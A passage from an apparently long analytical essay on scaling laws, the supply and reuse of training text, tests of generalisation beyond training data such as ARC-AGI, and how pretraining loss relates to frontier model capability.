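Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and the exponent b determines how steeply the error falls. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always removes the same share of the remaining error. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Task | What the score counts | Exponent b | Error left after 100 times the data |
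|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | images with the wrong first guess | 0.309 | 24% |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 25% |
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 55% |
| Language modelling by character | loss | 0.094 | 65% |
| Language modelling by word | loss | 0.066 | 74% |

Earlier theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would leave 10 percent or 1 percent of the error after training on 100 times more data. On real tasks, the error fell much more slowly, and language was the slowest. The exponent also depended on the scoring rule. With the same kind of network and the same pictures, an image classifier's exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488 when a answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses.

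Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the network does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers, which chose among a thousand labels, stayed there until they had about 25 pictures per label. The power-law region comes next. In the last region, the error levels off because some examples have wrong labels and others are ambiguous. They saw this levelling off only in toy problems. The small-data region is a reason for caution about step 2, since a network that shows no skill at a task may have seen too few relevant examples.

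Changing the network's design moved the curves up or down but barely changed their slope. The exponent was about 0.30 for two speech recognisers with quite different designs, and about 0.066 for three designs of word-level language model. Hestness and colleagues point out that a steeper curve would require a network to get more and more out of each additional example. None of their networks did this. If data alone made a system a better learner, the effect could have appeared here, so its absence fits step 2. The evidence is weak, however, because the networks had no means of changing how they trained.

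### Diminishing returns and the loss floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made similar measurements at OpenAI with transformers, the network design behind most current language models. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one large network on subsets of a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The datasets in the study ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell, and fitted this formula:

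$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

D is the number of training tokens, and D_c is a constant of about 54 trillion. Its value depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so it has no fundamental meaning.

Cutting the loss by 10 percent requires about 3 times as much data (0.9^(−1/0.095)), and halving it requires about 1,500 times as much (2^(1/0.095)). These figures are very sensitive to small differences in the exponent. A joint fit to network size and data in the same paper gave an exponent of 0.103. With that exponent, halving the loss requires about 840 times as much data.

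These gains are larger than they may sound. For the biggest dataset, the formula gives a loss of about 2.1, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 12 percent for the correct next token. Halving the loss would raise that probability to 35 percent.

The formula must eventually break down, because it implies that the loss can fall to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and even the best possible model can't reliably guess the name a novelist will give a new character. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that the loss must have a floor above zero, but left it out of the formula because their networks showed no sign of approaching it.

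Most later work includes the floor. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, trace the usual formula to a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the same form in 2022, and researchers now call it the Chinchilla formula, after one of DeepMind's models. As Xu, Wu and colleagues write it in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), it is

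$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to their experimental results. E is the loss floor, which remains however large the network and dataset become.

If loss has a floor that more data can't push it below, each further percentage cut takes more data as the loss approaches that floor. Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford fitted curves of the form E + B/D^β to their results in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where D is the amount of data and E is the floor. They estimated β at 0.23 to 0.24 and E at 1.89 to 1.96. With a standard training method and 200 million tokens, their loss was 3.75. If β is 0.235 and E is 1.9, more data can remove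 at most 1.85 of that. The first 5 percent cut in total loss takes 1.6 times the data. Once the loss is down to 2.1, which would take about 2.6 trillion tokens, another 5 percent cut takes 24 times the data. No amount of data could halve the original loss, because half of 3.75 is 1.875, which is below the floor. The fit rests on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, so these figures illustrate the effect of a floor and aren't forecasts.

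The exponent of 0.235 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so the gain over an exponent of 0.095 is smaller than the two numbers suggest. At 200 million tokens, doubling the data cuts the total loss by 7.4 percent under the formula with a floor and by 6.4 percent under the formula without one. At a loss of 2.1, doubling the data cuts the total loss by only 1.4 percent under the formula with a floor. The floor is a limit on prediction, and its height does not show how much skill a network needs to get close to it.

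### Where the exponents come from

For years researchers could measure these exponents but could not calculate them for real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent β from two measurable properties of the text. In their explanation, more data lets a model use words further back in the text.

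A mention of an umbrella makes the word "rain" more likely in the same sentence, and slightly more likely fifty words later. In general, the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c). A sample of D tokens also contains coincidences, whose typical size is D^(−1/2), and a model can't distinguish a real link from a coincidence of the same size. The greatest distance at which links are still detectable is therefore

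$$n^* = D^{1/(2c)}$$

Longer context makes the next token more predictable. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−g), where g is the other measured property. Substituting n* for n gives

$$L - E \;\propto\; D^{-g/(2c)}$$

so β equals g/(2c). For a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured c = 0.88 and g = 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, c = 0.94 and g = 0.265 give 0.141. By the same reasoning, making use of twice as much context takes 3.4 times the data for the stories and 3.7 times for Wikipedia.

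They then trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the learning curves matched the predicted slopes within the margin of error. The test partly depends on neural networks, because the estimate of g comes from the losses of trained models. However, several quite different kinds of model gave consistent values, including one that only looks up matching passages in the text.

The theory also explains why design has so little effect on the slope. If a network quickly learns to use any link that the data reveal, the slope depends on how fast new links become detectable, which is a property of the text. Networks that are slow to use such links should do worse. Kaplan and colleagues had seen something similar in LSTMs, an older design that matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where distant context helps. The exponent isn't fixed,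 though, because a design can also beat the predicted slope, as convolutional networks do in some artificial languages.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory only where the usable context is a few tens of tokens. Current models handle more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions, and a different effect may limit them. If the theory holds at that scale, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor, and it doesn't change how quickly models improve as data is added.

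### How much text there is

Diminishing returns matter more because the supply of text is limited. The best-known estimate of that supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. The paper estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that the largest training sets will reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032.

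Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the calculation in the full paper, which they have revised since its first version. They started with estimates of about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this comes to roughly 510 trillion tokens. They judged that between 10 and 40 percent of this was good enough for training, then multiplied the result by up to five because a model can learn more by training on the same text several times. The 300 trillion therefore includes the benefit of repetition, and the amount of distinct usable text is smaller.

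In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. They would get there sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many do to make the finished model cheaper to run. In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It changed the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and scientific papers.

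Some languages have much less text than others. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for just 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets.

How much the remaining text would lower the loss depends heavily on the loss floor. Going from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens cuts the loss by 28 percent under the formula without a floor, but by only 4 percent under the one with a floor of 1.9. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the experiments. Still, running out of text would be less of a setback if the loss is already close to the floor, because more text would lower the loss very little.

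### Training on the same text again

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3 percent. Developers will increasingly have enough computing power to train on the same text many times. To find out what repeated training can achieve, they limited their data to 200 million tokens and set no limit on computation.

With the standard method, extra computation soon stopped helping. After too many passes over the training text, the networks began to memorise it and their loss on new text rose, which is called overfitting. Bigger networks also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this, because it pulls a network's weights towards zero during training and so makes memorisation harder. The best setting for the larger networks was about 30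 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as the networks grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard method.

Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, training several networks on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. They estimate that an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Part of that gain is extrapolated, but an actual ensemble of five networks matched the standard method given 3.75 times as much text. They also compressed an ensemble into a single small network that kept most of its advantage.

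In a 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues trained networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on 100 million to 400 million tokens, hiding random tokens in some of the input to make the networks rely less on memorised phrases. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that the Chinchilla formula fits repeated data poorly. Because the formula adds separate penalties for limited network size and limited text, it implies that a shortage of text harms small and large networks equally. In their experiments, it harmed larger networks more.

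In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained networks of 153 million to 1.5 billion weights on pools of 0.333, 1 and 3 billion tokens. The main change was to reduce the batch size, the number of passages a network processes before each update to its weights. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which seems to discourage memorisation. On the 1-billion-token pool, they raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20 for the largest network and from 40 to 112 for the smallest. Joining the documents in a new order on every pass, along with changing how the network represents tokens, raised these numbers to 32 and 240. A larger pool of distinct text still gave a lower final loss.

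Training with small batches is slow because each update can start only after the previous one finishes. Min extrapolates that a network with 70 billion weights would need about 214 passes over 10 trillion tokens to get close to its best loss, which would take 22.6 years on about 6,000 high-end chips. Min offers this figure only as an illustration because it lies far outside the measured range, but it suggests that training could take too long before repeating the data stops helping.

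Together these methods might increase the effective stock of text severalfold. The largest pool in any of these repetition experiments is a hundred-thousandth of Epoch's 300 trillion tokens, so it is uncertain whether the gains would hold at full scale. Even if they did, a fivefold increase in effective data would remove only about a third of the loss above the floor. The gains also came from people changing the training method while the data stayed the same, so they don't count as gains from "more data by itself" in the narrow sense.

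### Data that isn't language

Another response to data scarcity is to generate data with a simple program. Finzi and colleagues found that some cellular automata produce data with a lot of learnable structure. Several groups have tried using such data for "pre-pretraining", which means training a network on artificial sequences before training it on text. They hope, for instance, that learning to track nested brackets will help a network handle nested clauses.

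Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested pre-pretraining on brackets, automata, artificial lists of names and values, and computer code. When total computation was the same, pre-pretraining never led to a lower loss on text than training only on ordinary language, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and training only on language meant repeating them. When pre-pretraining received extra computation, brackets and automata helped networks that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens.

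They also reproduced an earlier result in which automata lowered the loss by about 0.055. When they changed the random initial values of the network's token representations, results improved both with and without automata and the gap between the two closed, so the benefit had apparently depended on poor initial values.

Networks largely forgot the artificial tasks once they began training on text. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve their prediction of text. These results modestly support step 2 of the four-step argument, since skill at brackets and automata carried over to language only when there was very little text to learn from. They don't bear directly on text that language models generate, which is a different kind of data.

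### From loss to other tasks

Nearly all of these scores are for new examples from the same source as the training data. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their networks on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. As the networks grew, the loss on these sources fell too, staying a roughly constant amount above the loss on the original source. The improvement therefore carried over to other collections of text, but the task was still to predict the next token.

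A small change in average loss can also hide larger changes on individual tokens and tasks. The token-hiding method lowered the loss of the largest network that Xu and colleagues trained from 3.347 to 3.317, or about 1 percent. But the loss fell by at least 1 on 6.6 percent of tokens and rose by at least 1 on 5.4 percent. The same network improved on six of eight measures of performance on other tasks, and gained 10.2 percentage points on one set of yes-or-no questions. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble beat their best standard network by 9 percent on average across three simple question-answering tests. Lower loss often comes with better answers, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much the answers will improve, or on which tasks.

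Text about improving AI systems makes up a very small share of the web, so a network could become much better at that work, or no better at all, with hardly any change in its average loss. The closest example of self-programming in these papers comes from Stern and colleagues, who had a language model choose some of the settings for their training runs. The model proposed each new combination based on the results of earlier trials. It needed fewer trials than a standard search program, but people had decided what it could adjust and how to score the results.

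## Experiments that test models away from their training data

Learning curves mostly measure a network's performance on new examples from the same source as its training data, so they provide little evidence about step 2, the claim that training yields skill only at the training task and similar tasks. To test that claim, researchers need to know what a model has seen and then give it something measurably different. They can do this precisely with small models trained from scratch on artificial data. For large models, they have to estimate what the training data contained, or write new tests and keep them secret.

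### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", it continues with "maison". The model's weights don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

In-context learning counts against the strong reading of step 2, on which training can't produce any skill beyond the training task and closely related tasks. Developers scored the model only on predicting text, but it also acquired a method for learning from examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody builds this method into the network or its training procedure, and that the usual text collections contain very few passages laid out as worked examples. In-context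 learning also counts against the view of Walsh, who saw no reason to expect a system that gets better at tasks to get better at learning.

A defender of the argument can reply that ordinary text rewards the same ability, since a reader who understands how a glossary is organised can predict its next entry. As with the detective novel, the dispute is then about step 3. Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on richly structured data leaves reusable parts inside a network. One known part, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next, which is useful in almost any kind of text.

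Alternatively, the examples may only determine which of its existing skills the model uses, since French vocabulary is all over the web. To distinguish this from real learning, researchers need a complete list of the tasks the model has trained on, which is only possible in an artificial setting.

### How many different tasks a model needs

Raventós and colleagues built such a setting from linear regression, the problem of predicting a number from other numbers. In a simple version, each task has one hidden multiplier w, and the prompt gives pairs of numbers in which y is w times x, plus some noise. Suppose the training tasks used only the multipliers 2 and 5. The model is then given a prompt that pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and has to predict the number that goes with 4. The right answer is 12, because the multiplier is 3, which was not used in training.

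One way to answer is to consider only the multipliers from training and weight each by how well it fits the examples:

$$\text{weight of } w \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the main experiment. The squared errors add up to 5 for a multiplier of 2 and to 20 for a multiplier of 5. Almost all the weight therefore goes to 2, and the answer is 8. No method has a lower expected loss on the training tasks, but this one fails when the multiplier is 3.

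Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, allows for any multiplier:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{15}{5.25} \approx 2.86$$

This gives 11.4, and more examples would bring it closer to 12. Raventós and colleagues compared a model's predictions with those of the two methods, which showed whether the model was recognising old tasks or solving new ones.

In the real experiment, each task had eight hidden numbers and the prompt contained up to 16 examples. The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the first method, doing very well on tasks from its training data but poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression, and with tens of thousands of tasks it solved new ones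 about as well as any method could.

They then held the number of tasks fixed and raised the number of sequences to as many as 512 million, giving the model more examples of the same tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model away from ridge regression and made it less suited to new tasks. The effect reversed above a threshold in task diversity, and with 32,768 tasks or more, the extra data moved the model closer to ridge regression.

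The threshold was low compared with the number of possible tasks. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the count of hidden numbers, from about 16,000 tasks with eight numbers to about 65,000 with 32. Covering the possible tasks densely would have taken exponentially more, so the model wasn't just matching each new task to a similar one from its training.

Surprisingly, the models that generalised were not the best possible at their training task. The first method always has the lower training loss, yet above the threshold more training made the models less like it. Raventós and colleagues suspect that the training procedure tends to produce the more general solution. Stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation, lowered the threshold, though it also made the models less accurate. Making a small network larger raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network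 can memorise more tasks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of step 2, but the new tasks had the same form as the old ones and differed only in the hidden numbers.

### Combining familiar skills

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested models further from their training data. They used a similar set-up at Google DeepMind, but trained a network with 9.5 million weights on two families of task at once. In one pairing, an output depended on all 20 input numbers in one family and on only two of them in the other. After 16 examples, the network predicted about as well as a model trained only on the right family, so having to choose between the families barely reduced its accuracy. Models trained on only one family did badly on the other, even though both families were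 linear.

The next test paired straight lines with waves. The model could continue either one, but when given a weighted sum of the two, it made reasonable predictions only if one dominated. Otherwise, its predictions became erratic and no longer followed the examples in the prompt. The researchers also tried waves of unusual frequency. Most training waves had frequencies near 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had one below 0.01 or above 5. The model predicted waves of fairly rare frequencies well but failed at the extremes.

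Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on any broad ability to generalise. Their experiment does not contradict the one by Raventós and colleagues, because that one tested new members of a single family, whereas a sum of a line and a wave belongs to neither training family. Training on two families also gives a model little reason to learn that families can be added together. Neither team trained a model on thousands of families to see whether a similar threshold exists for the number of families. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried representing numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but that version barely learned, so the link to language is untested.

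Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested combinations more directly. Their tasks use two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the answer.

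When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, 100 percent of the models' responses were completely correct. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs were then tested on the fourth, moving a letter twice. Only 0.01 percent of their responses were completely correct, although they had seen the moving operation many times in other pairs. When the test included an operation missing from the training data, no responses were completely correct.

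The pattern of mistakes suggests copying, although exact matching is a strict standard and the responses to the unseen pair were often close to correct. The models wrote the right steps for that pair and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, they trained on the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every answer right, but always with the wrong steps. The order doesn't affect the final string, so they could repeat the procedure they knew and still reach the right answer.

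Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and some added or dropped letters, which brought the length back to four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting a meaningless token into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing a token. The results were similar for networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and for two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, after further training on the letter tasks.

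This is the best controlled evidence for step 2, and it shows that size alone doesn't solve the problem. However, the training data, though huge, had very little diversity. There are 309 million possible six-letter strings, but the models never saw more than a few pairs of operations. Given the regression results, we should expect a model trained on so few tasks to memorise them. The experiment would be much stronger evidence against the opposing view if models still failed after training on thousands of different operations in varied combinations.

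Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned to handle the missing pair when examples of it made up just 0.015 percent of the data in a further round of training. They took this as a sign that the models need to see similar patterns. It also suggests that the models already had most of the abilities they needed, since so few examples couldn't have taught the whole task.

Studies have found evidence both for and against language models generalising beyond their training data. In several studies, models lost accuracy when a mathematics problem included an irrelevant phrase or a puzzle passed a certain level of complexity. In others, models generalised reliably when the training and test cases shared an underlying structure, and improved greatly when the training data spelled out the intermediate steps in more detail. In arithmetic, models generalised well only after researchers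 changed how the network represents digit positions. Some failures away from the training data therefore depend on the network's design or the form of the examples, and adding more data of the same kind changes neither.

### Rare things in web data

With real data, researchers can at least count how often something appears. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of bird, appeared in five collections of captioned pictures from the web. It compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, of which 10 match pictures with captions and 24 generate pictures from text. Developers often call such models "zero-shot", meaning that they handle categories nobody trained them on specifically.

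Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data, so each tenfold increase in examples brought roughly the same gain. That gain takes 900 more pictures for a bird that has 100, but 9 million more for a bird that has a million. The "zero-shot" successes therefore depended heavily on how many examples of a concept the models had already seen.

The researchers also tested whether models might do better on frequent concepts because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million. Performance dropped, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a different mix of concepts. The study mostly compares different concepts, though, and common things may also be easier to recognise. A cleaner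 experiment would vary the frequency of the same concept.

The counts also help distinguish the amount of data from its diversity. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection. The collections ranged from 3 million to 400 million pictures and their makers had filtered them differently, yet the concepts' relative frequencies were strongly correlated across collections, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97. A bigger sample of the web therefore contains more examples of every concept, including rare ones, but in similar proportions, so most of the new material repeats what was already common.

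Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty picture-matching models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of common categories. The gap was smaller for the higher-capacity models. Among those, each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved, even though the data remained lopsided.

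If something similar holds for text, a rare skill such as redesigning a training algorithm would improve slowly as developers add ordinary web pages, but it might improve quickly if they added a modest number of documents on that subject. The log-linear trend therefore doesn't show that data can't help, and it suggests that targeted data is valuable.

### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

The best-known test of large models on unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, explains that the organisers keep some puzzles private so that nobody can train on them. Members of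 the public with no training could solve all the puzzles, and each one in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two people.

For years, these puzzles were often cited as evidence that language models can't go beyond their training data. During a 2024 competition, the best score on the first version rose from 33 to 55.5 percent. ARC Prize (2024) noted with surprise that progress was similar on a separate leaderboard that allowed the largest language models and about a thousand times the computing budget. Broad training on the web seemed to give those models little advantage. A year later, the best competition entry scored 24 percent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

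As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It also mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. A network of that size can't hold much of the web, so broad knowledge isn't the only way to make progress on these puzzles.

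The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small computer games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score is the square of the ratio of a strong first-time human player's action count to the player's own, with a maximum of 1, so taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25 percent.

When the ARC-AGI-3 test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In an experiment from that time that fits step 2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game with a scaffold that people had written for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

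By December, the best score under the same standard set-up was 81.2 percent. The table gives the late-2026 results from ARC Prize and Faisal. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The developer's set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
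| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The difference between the columns is also a reason to interpret earlier failures cautiously. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored far higher once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. A low score may mean that a model can't learn a game's rules, or only that the software around it didn't preserve what it had learned.

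ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines in more detail how one model played. With its developer's set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It invented a compact notation for the rules of each game and used it to plan. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the guards' patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra had thus built itself a modest, temporary scaffold without being told the game's rules.

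These results are strong evidence that trained models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, but they show much less about the effect of more data by itself. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 81.2 percent in about nine months, while web text grows by only a few percent a year. Other changes must explain most of the rise, likely including reinforcement learning.

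ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. The foundation is looking for ways to test open-ended invention and recursive self-improvement. According to Faisal, it plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 that requires new ideas.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A puzzle kept secret is new to a model, but the model may have trained on other puzzles of the same type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this problem about Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the private ones, though whether it did is unknown.

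Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, suggest a narrower improvement. Opus 5 gained much less there over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. That lower score resembles the failures on letter puzzles, although a single game is weak evidence and stronger models have appeared since.

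For models trained on much of the web, nobody has a good measure of how far a test is from the training data. Zhao and colleagues note that companies don't disclose what their models trained on. Even full disclosure wouldn't be enough, because it isn't clear how to divide a collection of text into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues point out. A regression problem has a known number of hidden variables, but a model might learn both debugging and English grammar from one discussion of a software bug. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of the difficulty, since no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found, but the training data may still contain the methods needed.

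The same ambiguity affects step 3. Much of the work of improving an AI system is solving new instances of familiar problems, such as finding out why a training run is slow. The web contains a great variety of such problems, and the regression experiments suggest that this variety can be enough for a model to solve new ones. Other improvements require combining familiar techniques in ways nobody has tried, and the small models failed at new combinations after seeing only a few. A few examples repaired the letter-puzzle models, but for a new type of network, the equivalent examples would have to come from experiments.

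## The record of frontier models: prediction accuracy against general ability

ARC Prize's scores measure what a model can do, but not how well it predicts text. To find out whether ability and prediction improve together in the largest models, outsiders also need those models' pretraining losses, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI released its figures in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Outsiders can use these figures to examine Pachocki's view that general ability comes from better prediction.

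### Abilities that appeared as the loss fell

OpenAI's series begins with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Each figure is the loss of a base model, which has finished pretraining but has had no reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out data, which came from its own codebase. Pachocki associates the losses with these abilities:

| Model | Loss | Ability |
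|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | strong mathematics and cybersecurity |
| A model used on open problems | about 0.76 | groundbreaking mathematical results |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says that after the upgrade to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to come one after another.

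The fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki puts the argument in terms of compression. A compressor can use a model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, so that a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A million tokens then take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 at 0.76. To shrink the file further, a model has to find regularities that it previously missed. In a codebase, these might include what a function is for or which mistake a test is meant to catch.

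On this view, pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting or reinforcement learning then brings them out. Studies of smaller models give this view some support. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, loss strongly predicted how well models learned from examples in the prompt, whatever their size. Other work found that scores on common multiple-choice benchmarks are much harder to predict from loss, partly because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

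OpenAI's series of models was a weak test of Pachocki's claim. As Pachocki stresses, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so a surprising ability at almost any loss would have fitted the claim. The models were also improving in many ways at once, and two things that both improve over time will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection in the newsletter thezvi, though he accepts Pachocki's account of what happened. A better test would compare models with the same loss.

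### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, compares loss with a capability index in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best-known is Epoch AI's ECI. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also includes internal benchmarks.

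*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical technique for comparing test-takers who have answered different questions. In its standard form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and then finds the values that best fit the observed scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

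A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 0.1, a model scores 73 percent when its ability is 10 points above the difficulty and 88 percent when it is 20 points above. The method can therefore rank models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

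| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability, so loss alone does not determine ability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the ECI. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

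One comparison in the table supports Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. A single pair of models is weak evidence, especially as they differed in other ways, but the result is what we'd expect if better prediction helps when the later training is similar.

### What reinforcement learning added

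A base model asked to multiply 47 by 86 and answer immediately must produce the first digit without written working. A reasoning model can first write that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and that 47 times 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. Reinforcement learning over many problems makes the model better at breaking a question into parts, noticing mistakes and trying another approach.

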